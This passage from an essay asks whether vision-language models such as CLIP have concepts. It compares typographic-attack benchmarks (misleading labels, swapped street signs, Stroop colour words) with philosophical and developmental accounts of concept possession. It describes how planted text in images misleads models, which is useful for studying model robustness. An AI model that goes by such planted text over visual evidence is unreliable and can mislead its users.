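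A larger language model usually helped, but a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 71.0%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. The two most robust models were GPT-4o, which fell from 99.48% to 96.82%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 99.31% to 91.13%. The best models available by mid-2025 could nearly always identify an ordinary object beside a misleading note, at least when the question was clear and there were only two options.

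### Street signs from another continent

Newer models still make mistakes when the writing is plausible evidence. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to give the coordinates where photographs were taken. Signs and scenery can point to different places even in an unaltered photograph. In Holland, Michigan, for example, signs may suggest the Netherlands while the surroundings suggest North America.

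For each of 5,111 photographs, an image-editing model produced four altered versions. One had up to three pieces of writing removed. The others replaced the writing with text that fitted the location, with unrelated text, or with the name of a place on another continent. The score for an answer depends on its distance *d* from the true location in kilometres:

score = 100 × exp(−0.005*d*)

An answer that is 138 km out scores 50, and one that is 1,000 km out scores less than 1.

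| Model | Unaltered photograph | Writing removed | False place name | Answers within 50 km of the false place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 25.9 | 13.8% |

False place names lowered the average score of all 20 models. The median error across the group rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. Where the researchers could find coordinates for the false place, 6.5% to 20.1% of answers were within 50 km of it, depending on the model.

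The total drop in score overstates how far the false writing misled the models, because replacing a genuine sign also removes a useful cue. The average score fell from 47.1 to 29.9 with a false place name, but just erasing the writing lowered it to about 37.7. More than half of the drop therefore came from losing the genuine writing, and the rest came from adding the false name.

Following the writing is also less obviously a mistake than it was with the apple. Street signs are usually excellent evidence of where a street is. Someone who saw the name of a Spanish town on several signs in an unfamiliar street could reasonably conclude that the street was in Spain.

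The models' failure to detect the conflict is harder to excuse. Li and colleagues asked two of them to describe the visual and written evidence separately and judge whether the two kinds of evidence agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the conflict in only 14.2% of the images with false place names, and GPT-4o mini in 32.8%. A prompt designed to help the models detect such conflicts raised Gemini's rate to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o mini's to 19.3%.

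### Colour words in the wrong ink

In the Stroop task, named after the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop, people see a colour word in ink of a different colour, such as "RED" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. The ink is clearly the right cue, and people should ignore the word because it carries no information about the ink.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, showed ten colour words in ten inks to CLIP and to SigLIP-2, a newer model that also matches images with text. Both models were perfect on the ten images in which word and ink agreed. On the other 90, their results varied greatly depending on what the captions described.

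| Captions to choose from | CLIP | SigLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The text says red", and so on | 97.8% correct | 100% correct |
| "The text is written in red color", and so on | 20.0% correct | 5.6% correct |

Guessing would give 10%, so SigLIP-2 did worse than chance at naming the ink.

CLIP's errors on real colour words may owe more to matching letters than to any conflict between the concepts of red and blue. To test whether the words' meaning was responsible, the researchers replaced them with scrambled nonsense words, and CLIP then chose the right ink about 78% of the time. But the scrambled words had neither a meaning nor a matching caption, so the lack of either could explain why CLIP made fewer errors. In a second control, the researchers printed the invented word "zarp" in each ink and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time, even though the word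 meant nothing.

CLIP also represents ink colour weakly. Teker and colleagues extracted one vector for each word and one for each ink colour from CLIP's image representations. The ink vectors were about half as long as the word vectors and were very similar to one another. Replacing one word's vector with another's always brought the image closer to the new caption than to the old one. Doing the same with ink colours worked in only 37% of cases.

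Models that answer questions can be told which cue to use, but their accuracy depends heavily on the wording. Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 31.1% of the mismatched images when told to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour, and on 60.0% when asked a shorter question that did not mention the word. In another experiment with nine wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The best wording was "What is the color of the letters in this picture?", while "State the ink color of the letters" gave 37%.

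Teker and colleagues attribute the differences to how specific and unambiguous the instructions were. That can't explain the gap between these two wordings, which are about equally clear and describe the same task. The model could evidently detect and report the ink, but whether it did depended on details of the wording that should have made no difference.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found near-perfect recognition of text colour across 15 newer models. But the written word can still affect their answers, especially when the question is part of the image. *What Color Is the Text?* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared giving models the question separately with writing it inside the picture. In tests the team ran in April and May 2026, moving the question into the picture raised the share of answers that repeated the written colour word from 13.5% to 25.0% for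 GPT-5.2, and from 8.0% to 14.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are for the harder of two sets of images, but all 16 models showed an increase.

Accuracy in this experiment was very low because models had to choose among 59 colour names, such as "bronze" and "denim". GPT-5.2 chose the exact name only about 7% of the time. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the word, Zhao and colleagues looked only at images where a model had named the ink correctly when the question was separate from the picture. When the question was inside the picture instead, the models answered with the written word for about 52% of these images.

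### How people handle the same conflict

People also find it hard to ignore the word. In Stroop's 1935 experiment, they took about 74% longer to name the ink colours of mismatched colour words than the colours of plain squares. Similarly, people name a picture more slowly when a conflicting word is printed over it, an effect known as picture-word interference. Conflict also causes more errors, but people still answer correctly most of the time.

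Teker and colleagues describe the models' preference for words as similar to that of humans. Both are biased toward the word, but a person may hesitate and still name the ink color correctly, whereas CLIP named the wrong color for 80% of the mismatched images.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because CLIP can't slow down when a task gets harder. It processes every image in a single pass, so a conflict that would slow a person down can only make CLIP less accurate. If this is right, newer models should do better when they can reason before answering. Several of the tests described here prevented that. Westerhoff and colleagues accepted only "(a)" or "(b)" as an answer, and Li and colleagues' main experiment allowed only a pair of coordinates. Those results may understate what the same models could do with more time.

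Someone who is slow to name blue ink because it spells "RED" still has the concepts of red and blue and knows to go by the ink. So interference alone doesn't show that a model lacks a concept. It matters more whether the model ends up answering from the right cue.

### Which cue should win?

A model that ignored writing would score perfectly on the sticky-note and ink-colour tests. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, object that such tests implicitly encourage models to ignore text. Many real tasks require both visual and written evidence, as when a driver has to see pedestrians and read traffic signs. In their benchmark, a model has to decide from the question whether to read the text or ignore it.

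As the earlier examples of the apple and the sealed tin showed, which cue to trust depends on the question and on what is in view. It also depends on what the viewer already knows. A badge reading "Maria" is good evidence of a stranger's name, but someone who recognises the wearer as their friend Anna can conclude that she has picked up the wrong badge.

No fixed pair of weights gives the right answer in all these cases. If the adding units gave 1.5 to the picture and 1.0 to the word, the labelled apple would count as an apple, but it would do so even when the question was what the label said. For a sealed tin labelled "peaches", the same weights might favour "metal cylinder" when someone asked what was in it.

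The checking unit seems to do better, but only because it relies on a signal, *c*, that is difficult to set correctly. To do so, a network has to detect that an apple's appearance contradicts the word "iPod", but a tin's appearance doesn't contradict the word "peaches". It therefore needs to represent that tins hide their contents and that an apple's skin doesn't conceal an iPod. The usual invariance test can't show whether a network has this information, because none of the test's images requires it.

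Making a model worse at reading doesn't supply the missing information either. Hufe and colleagues switched off the attention heads that CLIP uses for reading. This makes the model more likely to recognise the labelled apple, but probably less likely to identify the contents of the tin.

CLIP's image encoder processes the image before any caption can influence it, so it is hard for the question to determine whether to go by the object or the written word. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an instruction together with the image. In one experiment, the images showed an object from one ImageNet category with the name of another written over it. The encoder could represent either the object or the word, depending on the instruction.

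### A missing concept, poor weighting or an unclear task?

A model that calls an apple with an "iPod" label an iPod may not have the concept of an apple, or it may have the concept but give the label too much weight. It may also be answering a different question from the one the user meant.

The last explanation is especially plausible for CLIP, which receives captions to compare but no question. Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022), in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of an image correctly described by "building", "stand" and "note", which name the main object, the action and the writing. When they offered CLIP an object and a written word that were both correct, it chose the object for 50.3% of images and the word for the rest. For any one image, though, it usually strongly favoured one of the two, and the researchers could not predict which. They regard typographic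 attacks as a kind of "ambiguity attack", in which added text leads the model to read the text when the user wanted it to recognise an object.

They also showed that CLIP could do either task without any change to its own parameters. Captions that spelled out the task did not help consistently, so the researchers trained a small extra input to accompany every image, with one version for recognising objects and another for reading. CLIP chose the object for 99.5% of new images with the first version, and the written word for 99.2% with the second. But both answers were correct for these images, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra input would protect CLIP from false labels.

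Ambiguity about whether to name the object or the written word can't explain every failure. Typographic attacks worked on Goh and colleagues' linear probes, which used no captions and only had to assign images to ImageNet categories. Westerhoff and colleagues asked models what was depicted, so answering "taxi" because of a note with that word on it would be wrong.

Poor weighting fits these cases better, and researchers can measure it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) uses a method from the study of human perception. A model receives two slightly different cues to one quantity, for example a ruler in an image and a statement in words, and its answer shows how much weight it gives to each. If the errors from the two cues are independent and typically have sizes σᵢ for the image and σₜ for the text, the most accurate estimate gives the image a weight of

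*w* = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σᵢ² + 1/σₜ²)

If a model's length estimates are typically off by 1 cm when based on the image and 2 cm when based on the text, it should give the image a weight of 0.8. With estimates of 10 cm from the image and 12 cm from the text, the best answer would be 10.4 cm.

The study calculated these ideal weights from each model's errors when it had only one cue. The ideal average weight for the image ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 across the models, while the actual average ranged from 0.01 to 0.49. As the reliability of the cues changed, two of the Qwen models adjusted their weights almost exactly as they ideally should have, but Phi-4-multimodal made less than a quarter of the ideal adjustment. Relying too heavily on text is therefore a common fault, but models can avoid it.

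This method only partly applies to the labelled apple. Averaging makes sense for lengths, but no sensible answer lies between an apple and an iPod. And if the question is what the label says, the fruit's appearance is irrelevant, however reliable it is.

*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) provides evidence that models can fail to use what they see. It gave models images with written descriptions that were sometimes false. When 13 models only had to check a description against the image, they rejected false ones 85.3% of the time. But when they had to complete a task with a false description present, they got 32.5% of the answers wrong. The error rate fell to 25.5% when they were told to rely on the image first.

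Almost all of the improvement came from cases in which the model had rejected the false description when checking it. The error rate in those cases fell from 27.6% to 19.7%, but it stayed at about 59% in cases where the model had failed to detect that the description was false. Some errors therefore came from failing to detect the contradiction and others from failing to act on it, and the instruction helped only with the second kind.

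Given these results, a single mistake is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, since a different wording or instruction may correct it. Failure would be stronger evidence if it persisted across different wordings and label sizes, and when the model had time to reason. But a correct answer about the apple is also weak evidence that the model has the concept, because it could come from ignoring all writing. A better test would put labels on both apples and tins, and ask about the objects, their contents and the labels. A model could not pass this test by always following the label, which would be wrong for the apple, or by always going by appearance, which would not reveal what is in a sealed tin.

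## What do philosophical accounts require for having a concept?

A model might give the right answers about apples, tins and their labels in every combination. Whether having the concept of an apple requires that much, or more, depends on what having a concept is. Some philosophers ask what makes an internal state, such as the firing of a neuron, stand for spiders in particular. Others ask what a thinker must be able to do to have the concept of a spider. These are separate questions, because a system could contain a unit that stands for spiders and still lack the concept, or have the concept without any such unit.

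### Carrying information

Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from gauges and thermometers. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the reading makes this certain. In general, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. Dretske insists on certainty partly because information has to survive a chain of signals. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, two links of 0.91 each could give a combined probability of about 0.83, and the information would disappear although neither link had failed.

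Concepts arise through learning. Seeing an apple gives us information about its colour, its size and the bowl it lies in. Recognising it as an apple discards all of that and keeps only the fact that it is an apple. A child who learns what a bird is acquires a single internal response to birds of every colour, posture and shape, even if the sights that trigger it have nothing physical in common. This account is close to the reasoning behind the sufficiency view, and a unit that responds alike to photographs and drawings of spiders fits it well.

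The written word fits less well, because responding to it makes a unit look more abstract but also makes it a worse indicator of spiders. Suppose 100 images activate a unit, 60 showing a spider and 40 containing only the word "spider". When the unit is active, the probability that the image shows a spider is 0.6, so the unit does not carry the information that the image shows one. If the unit ignored writing, the probability would be 1.

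Writing can carry information about what is present. The label on a tank in a well-run zoo depends on which animal the keepers put inside, so a unit that responds to the label can carry that information too. The same word on a book cover carries no information about whether spiders are nearby. So what a unit's response to a word indicates depends partly on how reliably people label things, which can't be determined by recording from the unit. A defender of the sufficiency view could also say that the unit carries the information that an image has something to do with spiders. All 100 images do, but on this account the unit detects a topic, as Goh and colleagues proposed.

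Information in this sense is never false, whereas thoughts can be. Dretske explains the difference with maps. Blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water where a mapmaker has used it by mistake. Teaching similarly gives a child's internal response the role of carrying information about birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the response still has that role, so it misrepresents the aeroplane as a bird.

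It can be unclear which information a learner has picked up. All water contains oxygen, so a child who learned from samples of water might have learned to detect oxygen instead. Dretske suggests checking with rust, which contains oxygen but isn't water. Testing a unit for selectivity can rule out alternatives in the same way, provided the researcher thinks of the right ones.

CLIP learned only from captions, and this training rewarded it for responding to the printed word "spider" as well as to the animal. By Dretske's standard, the spider neuron probably acquired the function of indicating that a caption about spiders would fit the image, so its response to the word is not a mistake. An iPod unit's response to the apple labelled "iPod" may not be a mistake either, since someone who posted that photograph might well mention iPods.

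### "Spider", or "spider or the word 'spider'"?

A unit that fires for both spiders and the word "spider" might mean *spider*, in which case the word triggers it by mistake or by reminding a reader of spiders. Or it might mean *spider or the word "spider"*, in which case both responses are correct. The recordings are consistent with either meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. A better score on the invariance test doesn't help decide between the two meanings, because the more reliably a unit responds to the word, the harder it is to dismiss that response as a mistake.

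Fodor argued that Dretske's appeal to learning leaves the problem unsolved. Nobody can say exactly when a child has finished learning a word and started merely using it. And if a fox had turned up during a child's lessons about dogs, it would have triggered the same response, so the child might as well have learned *dog or fox*. CLIP's training stopped at a definite point, so the difficulty about timing doesn't arise. But the difficulty about foxes is worse for CLIP, because its training actually included written words. Stich worries more generally that indication and function together can't give a representation the precise content Dretske wants.

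In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Fodor offered a different solution, *asymmetric dependence*. Foxes make people think of dogs only because dogs do, since people mistake foxes for dogs. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too. But someone who learned to tell foxes apart would still think of dogs on seeing a dog. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a mental symbol means X if three conditions hold:

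1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Xs do, and the dependence doesn't also run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at the present moment, whatever the history of the links.

To apply this to the spider case, one removes each link in turn and asks whether the other survives.

| Link removed | A person who can read | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
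| From spiders to the symbol | The word stops causing it | The word probably still causes it |
| From the word to the symbol | Spiders still cause it | Spiders probably still cause it |
| What the symbol means | *Spider* | *Spider or the word "spider"* |

The written word "spider" makes a reader think of spiders because the reader knows that it refers to them. If the word had no link to spiders, it would bring something else to mind, or nothing. Someone who can't read still thinks of a spider on seeing one, so that response doesn't depend on knowing the written word.

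In CLIP, the two links seem to be independent. Materzyńska and colleagues used projections that could largely remove either reading or object recognition while keeping the other. Fodor regarded a symbol with independent links like these as genuinely disjunctive. The evidence is indirect, because the projections altered the encoder's whole output and nobody has separated the inputs to the spider neuron in the same way. But if the neuron is disjunctive, a person and CLIP could respond identically to a photograph, a drawing and a word even though their responses have different meanings.

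Asymmetric dependence has problems of its own. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, doubts that the dependence runs in only one direction even for pictures. If pictures of cats never prompted anyone to say "cat", the likeliest reason might be that most people no longer knew what cats looked like. Cats wouldn't prompt the word either. Putnam suggests a reply on Fodor's behalf, which is to require only that cats sometimes prompt the word, as they still would for a few biologists. (Putnam's discussion leaves out cases where someone says "cat" just because they see the letters C-A-T, which are the cases that matter most for the spider unit.)

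Pictures are a greater problem for CLIP, which encounters spiders only in images. According to the encyclopedia, if dogs caused a symbol only through one pattern of stimulation, Fodor's conditions would make the symbol mean that pattern. If dogs caused it through many patterns, such as looks and barks, there may be no single link on which all the others depend. Fodor's answer was that the list of ways a dog can look or sound is open-ended, and that an open-ended list can't take the place of dogs in a law.

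Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that an electrode could trigger almost any symbol in a brain, whether or not dogs did, so the second condition would almost never hold. Researchers routinely intervene on artificial networks in the same way. When Templeton and colleagues activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature directly, its activity did not depend on the bridge. Fodor could exclude such interventions, but he would have to do so without assuming in advance what the symbol means.

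### Recognising the same thing again

Ruth Millikan (2000), in *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, identifies having a concept with the ability to recognise the same thing again through diverse media and under diverse conditions, in order to collect knowledge about it and use what one has learned. Most of a thing's properties are hidden at any given moment. Sugar tastes sweet only in the mouth, and a man who knows Greek is seldom speaking it. It therefore helps to remember what one has learned about a thing, but one can use that memory only if one recognises the thing when it appears differently. Millikan's theory covers individuals such as Mama, stuffs such as milk and kinds such as mice.

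She counts language as one of those media, alongside light. For her, hearing someone talk about a spider is another way of encountering spiders, so a photograph and a word can both carry information about the same animal. This makes her account the most favorable to the invariance test.

One of her examples shows why the routes need to lead to a common symbol. Suppose someone knows that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the refrigerator. If their mind represents yogurt with a diamond in the first fact and a heart in the second, they won't be able to put the two facts together when they are hungry. A concept cell that responds to both Halle Berry's face and her name could provide a common symbol for her, connecting what a person reads about her with what they have seen of her.

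Millikan's account also allows for mistakes. She compares recognising things to walking, which people can do even though they sometimes trip. In *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998), she recalls that her mother, aged three, insisted that her own father was "Uncle Albert" when he came home without his beard. The child misidentified him, but "Uncle Albert" did not come to mean her father. By the same reasoning, a system that calls a labelled apple an iPod may have both concepts and have misapplied one.

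This reply works only if something besides the system's inclinations determines what its concept is about. Millikan appeals to function, or what an ability is for, given how it came about. The encyclopedia gives the example of rabbits with neurons that fire in response to dogs and make the rabbits freeze. Things that look like dogs also trigger the neurons, but only dogs eat rabbits. Millikan and Karen Neander therefore argue that the rabbits have these neurons because they help them avoid dogs, not lookalikes. Critics answer that avoiding predators of a certain kind explains the neurons equally well, so function can rule out some contents without determining a single one.

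An ability's function determines which responses count as errors. If a person has the ability to identify spiders because it helps them recognise real ones, then mistaking a rubber spider for a live one is an error, however regularly it happens. CLIP presumably has its spider neuron because the neuron helped to match images with captions, so its response to the written word again counts as a success.

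*Identifying, reidentifying, and misidentifying (1999)* objects that Millikan needs a standard for when a concept should become active, because mistakes are impossible without one, but that her rejection of defining descriptions makes the link between concept and object arbitrary. Her answer in *Images of Identity* (Millikan, 2021) appeals to evolutionary design. Biologists can tell how the human eye is meant to work even though many eyes work badly, and she thinks the same is true of the systems that keep track of sameness.

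But even Millikan does not accept invariance as sufficient. In *Content and Vehicle in Perception*, another chapter of her 2000 book, she rejects what she calls the "repetition view", that recognising something again is just repeating a response to it. Someone who sees the same apple twice and responds in exactly the same way both times may still not recognise it as the same apple. They must also be disposed to combine what they learned on the two occasions. From "A is smaller than B" and "C is smaller than D", a thinker can conclude that A is smaller than D only by taking B and C to be the same thing.

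Millikan applies the same standard to neurons that scientists describe as feature detectors. The final proof that a neuron detects a feature is that its firing guides the organism to take account of that feature, however well the firing matches it. A suitable experiment for pictures and words would teach a system in writing that an unfamiliar spider is venomous, then show it a photograph of the spider and see whether it used the fact.

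She also requires some grasp of what can be learned about a thing. For example, one can ask how tall Mama is but not how tall gold is, and one can ask for the melting point of gold but not of chairs in general. The invariance test doesn't measure this grasp.

In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), Millikan replaced shared concepts with *unicepts*, each of which belongs to one person. Millikan (2025) explains in *Unicepts* that a unicept links everything a person has gathered about a subject and refers to whatever that information is about. A unicept that mixes information about several things is equivocal, as people's idea of weight was before physicists distinguished it from mass. Several unicepts for one thing are redundant, as with "the morning star" and "the evening star". CLIP's neurons for unrelated places with similar names look equivocal, and separate image and caption features for one object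 look redundant.

Millikan mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but wrote fluently about clouds, trumpets and the colour red. Keller could not have responded to a photograph of a cloud. If she had the concept of a cloud, as Millikan's account implies, then responding to both pictures and words can't be necessary for having it.

### Constancy without concepts

In *Whats Inside a Thinking Animal* (2014), Millikan also treats colour constancy and shape constancy as capacities to recognise something again. Constancy is the ability to perceive a property as the same even when the sensory stimulation changes. A plate seen at an angle still looks round although its image on the retina is an ellipse, and white paper still looks white in shade.

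Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that constancies mark the difference between perceiving the world and merely reacting to stimulation, and that many animals have them, including some insects. But he does not think they require concepts. For Burge, concepts are components of propositional thoughts, which can be used in inference. A perception of a plate as round can be accurate or inaccurate even though it lacks the propositional structure of the thought that the plate is round.

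On this view, perception alone might be enough for responding alike to different photographs of a spider. But no perceptual constancy connects a spider's shape with the written word "spider", so a unit that responds to both must draw on something learned. This could be a simple association. The response therefore doesn't show that the unit contributes to propositional thought.

Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that perception itself delivers concepts such as *dog*. People can detect a category in pictures that appear for a few hundredths of a second or less, which seems to leave little time for a separate stage of thought. Ned Block replies in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that perception can sort things into categories without concepts. He points to infants, who see colours in categories well before they show signs of using colour concepts in thought. If Block is right, a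 unit could quickly sort spiders from everything else without that being evidence of a concept.

### Combining, judging and giving reasons

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans set a condition on propositional thought that he called the *Generality Constraint*. Someone who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. For example, a person who can think that a spider is hairy and that a tin is sealed should be able to entertain the thought that the tin is hairy, however unlikely. A person who can think of 10 subjects and 20 properties has 30 abilities, which combine to give 200 thoughts, minus any combinations that make no sense.

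The invariance test presents one subject at a time and includes no questions about its properties, so passing it does not satisfy the constraint, though the test may still detect part of what the constraint requires. Thinking that a spider is hairy and thinking that it is asleep should both use the same ability to think about the spider, and a unit active during both thoughts could help explain how they do.

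Critics usually object that Evans requires too much. A bee might combine a landmark with a direction and a distance, but with little else. Peter Carruthers argues that a concept need only combine with some others, and that bees meet this weaker requirement. Researchers would still have to test for combinations to show that an animal meets it.

Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), identifies each concept by a *possession condition*, which describes the judgements or inferences a thinker must find compelling, and on what grounds. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find it compelling to infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* together with *q*, and to infer each from "*p* and *q*". To have the concept *red*, roughly, a thinker must be willing to judge that something is red because it looks red in suitable conditions. The thinker must also understand that an object nobody is looking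 at can also be red.

Peacocke's approach comes closest to the authority view, because he holds that the evidence that justifies applying a concept helps determine which concept it is. Someone who judged blue ink to be red because it spelled "RED" would be using the wrong grounds. A unit that responds both to red ink and to the word "red" doesn't show which of them the system containing it would rely on. The right grounds would be harder to specify for *spider*, since many people leave difficult cases to biologists.

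Fodor (2004) rejects the whole approach. He quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who describes a consensus in cognitive science that knowing what a word means involves being able to tell the things it applies to from the things it doesn't. The invariance test belongs to this tradition. Fodor replies that having the concept *dog* is just being able to think about dogs as such, and that what someone knows or knows how to do doesn't determine whether they have it. A defender of Peacocke can answer that this leaves open what thinking about dogs as such consists in. Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence explains what would make a symbol refer to dogs, but it doesn't give a way to recognise that a system is thinking with the symbol.

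Robert Brandom argues that having a concept requires being able to reason with it. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to say "red" when it sees red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but the person also knows that anything red is coloured and not green, and can defend the report if challenged. For Brandom, these connections to other claims give the report its conceptual content, so nobody can have only one concept.

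A unit that responds to photographs, drawings and written names of spiders is like a parrot trained to say "spider" in response to all three. Responding to all three doesn't show that anything is inferred from the response. A better test would check whether the system that contains the unit also infers that the animal has eight legs and isn't an insect, and whether it would withdraw the claim on learning that the "animal" was made of rubber.

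Brandom's standard seems to exclude infants and animals, and he largely accepts this, distinguishing creatures that are aware of their surroundings from those that understand reasons. A second objection is that no two people draw exactly the same inferences, so two people might never share a concept. Brandom answers that people can communicate without matching inferences, as long as each keeps track of the commitments the other takes on by making a claim.

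### Perceptual records and three kinds of concept

Jesse Prinz argues that concepts stay much closer to perception. According to *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), people store perceptual records of dogs, including how they look, bark and feel. A *proxytype* is whatever part of this store a person can bring into working memory to stand for dogs on a particular occasion. A photograph and a word could call up different records without any one unit responding to both. Concept cells could still help link the records.

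The records are about dogs partly because of what causes them. Prinz requires that, other things being equal, dogs would activate the concept in all nearby possible worlds where the person has it (Artiga, 2012). He adds that the concept refers to what originally caused the person to form it. This second condition helps with the spider case in people, because most children see spiders, or pictures of them, before they can read, but it doesn't help with CLIP, whose training included both pictures and printed words from the start.

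Concepts such as *justice* are the obvious difficulty for Prinz because justice has no characteristic look. He replies that people can track abstract things through perceptible signs, emotional reactions and words, but he still has to explain what makes a record that includes courtrooms a record of justice.

Edouard Machery argues in *Doing without Concepts* (2009) that psychologists use "concept" for at least three kinds of stored knowledge. A prototype of skunks summarises their typical features, exemplars are memories of particular skunks, and a theory explains why skunks are as they are. A child who says that a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look like a cat is using something like a theory. All three kinds of knowledge could produce the same response to a photograph, a drawing and a word. Machery concludes that psychologists should drop the term "concept" and ask which kind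 of knowledge a person is using.

Defenders of hybrid theories object that a prototype, some exemplars and a theory could be parts of a single concept. Machery replies that parts of one concept should be coordinated. If they lead to conflicting judgements, the thinker should be prepared to give up one judgement in light of the other. The labelled apple is a close parallel. A system that treated "it looks like an apple" and "it is labelled iPod" as unrelated verdicts, with no tendency to revise either, would lack the coordination Machery expects within one concept.

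Machery also points out that philosophers and psychologists often ask different questions. Philosophers tend to ask what allows someone to have thoughts about dogs at all, while psychologists ask what knowledge people use when they sort or reason about dogs. The accounts above therefore don't all compete, and a psychologist could learn something useful from a unit that met none of the philosophical conditions.

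### Unit and thinker

| Account | What it requires | Does invariance across pictures and words meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | A learned response with the role of carrying a certain piece of information | Yes, but the information may be about a topic |
| Fodor (1990) | Other causes of the symbol depend on its subject | Only if the response to the word depends on the response to the thing |
| Millikan | An ability to recognise the same thing again and use what one knows about it | Largely, if the system uses the response |
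| Burge | A component of propositional thought | No |
| Evans | Free combination with other concepts | No |
| Peacocke | Judgement on the right grounds | No |
| Brandom | A place in giving and asking for reasons | No |
| Prinz | Perceptual records that can stand for the subject | Partly, and one unit need not respond to everything |
| Machery | Stored knowledge of one of several kinds | It doesn't show which kind |

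The accounts most favorable to the test mostly explain what an internal state is about. Dretske identifies concepts with types of internal structure, and Fodor identifies them with mental symbols, so a single unit could in principle be a concept. This supports the part of the sufficiency view that says a unit can stand for something. The claim that the brain or network therefore has the concept needs further support, because even Fodor equates having a concept with being able to think about what the concept represents.

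The other accounts mention activities that a single unit can't perform. Combining *spider* with *hairy* takes at least two representations and a way to join them. Judging something by how it looks requires both an experience and a judgement. Giving a reason requires other claims to appeal to. A unit might contribute to each of these activities, but it is the person who performs them.

Millikan's account supports the same conclusion for a different reason. In *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends* (2014), she replies to her critics that a concept is an ability, and that an ability isn't a process, although processes usually implement it. A unit's firing could be one step in the process by which a person recognises spiders. But the ability also involves storing, retrieving and acting on facts about spiders, and these activities depend on the rest of the system. H.M.'s largely intact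 general knowledge and CLIP's ability to recognise people for whom it has no dedicated neuron both fit this distinction between unit and system.

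## Must someone who has a concept know which cue is authoritative?

Most philosophical accounts credit concepts to whole thinkers, so the authority view is best read as a claim about thinkers too. Stated exactly, it holds that someone has the concept of an apple only if, when cues disagree about whether something is an apple, that person knows which cue settles the matter. "Knows" could mean several things here:

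- The *weighing requirement*: when cues conflict, the person usually judges by the authoritative one.
- The *correction requirement*: the person can notice having gone by the wrong cue and change the judgement.
- The *explanation requirement*: the person can say what makes something an apple.

A person or a model can meet one of these conditions without the others. A mushroom picker may correctly sort edible species from poisonous ones for forty years without knowing how they do it. Someone who always mistakes iron pyrites for gold but always accepts the assayer's verdict weighs cues badly but corrects mistakes well. CLIP with its reading heads switched off would usually call the labelled apple an apple, but it cannot find out when it is wrong.

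Children are a good test of all three requirements because they learn about a concept gradually. If they clearly have a concept years before they know what determines whether something falls under it, then any requirement they fail during those years is too strong.

### Pictures and the things they show

Infants respond alike to an object and a picture of it long before they understand what a picture is. *Do Both Pictures and Words Function as Symbols* (Preissler and Carey, 2004) reviews research in which five-month-olds who had grown used to an object treated a picture of it as familiar too, and took more interest in pictures of other things. Infants can also tell objects and pictures apart, yet nine-month-olds try to pick photographed objects off the page, and one psychologist's son, at 16 months, tried to step into a picture of a shoe. Such behaviour stops at about 19 months. So for roughly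 a year, an infant could pass a version of the invariance test without knowing that a real shoe can be worn and a pictured one can't.

Soon afterwards, children start to treat some cues as better than others. In an experiment by Dare Baldwin that Preissler and Carey describe, the experimenter waited until a child of 18 or 19 months was looking at an unfamiliar toy, then looked into a bucket and exclaimed, "Look, it's a modi." The children checked where the experimenter was looking and applied the word to the thing in the bucket. If they had simply linked words with whatever they were looking at, they would have called the toy a modi.

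Preissler and Carey set up a similar contest between a picture and an object. They taught 20 children aged about two the word "whisk" using only a small line drawing, which they paired with the word about five times. Then they put the drawing beside a real whisk, which the children had not seen before, and asked for "a whisk". Eleven children chose the real whisk alone, nine chose both, and none chose the drawing alone. One child held up the whisk and named it, then held up the drawing and added, "And this is a picture of a whisk!"

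A preference for solid objects doesn't explain these choices, because all 17 children who gave a clear answer chose the drawing when the alternative was an unfamiliar kitchen gadget. A preference for novelty doesn't explain them either. Other children learned the word "ziff" for the gadget itself and then saw the gadget beside a drawing of it. The drawing was the new item, but no child chose it alone. At 18 months, ten of 15 children gave a clear answer about the whisk, and all ten included the real whisk in their choice.

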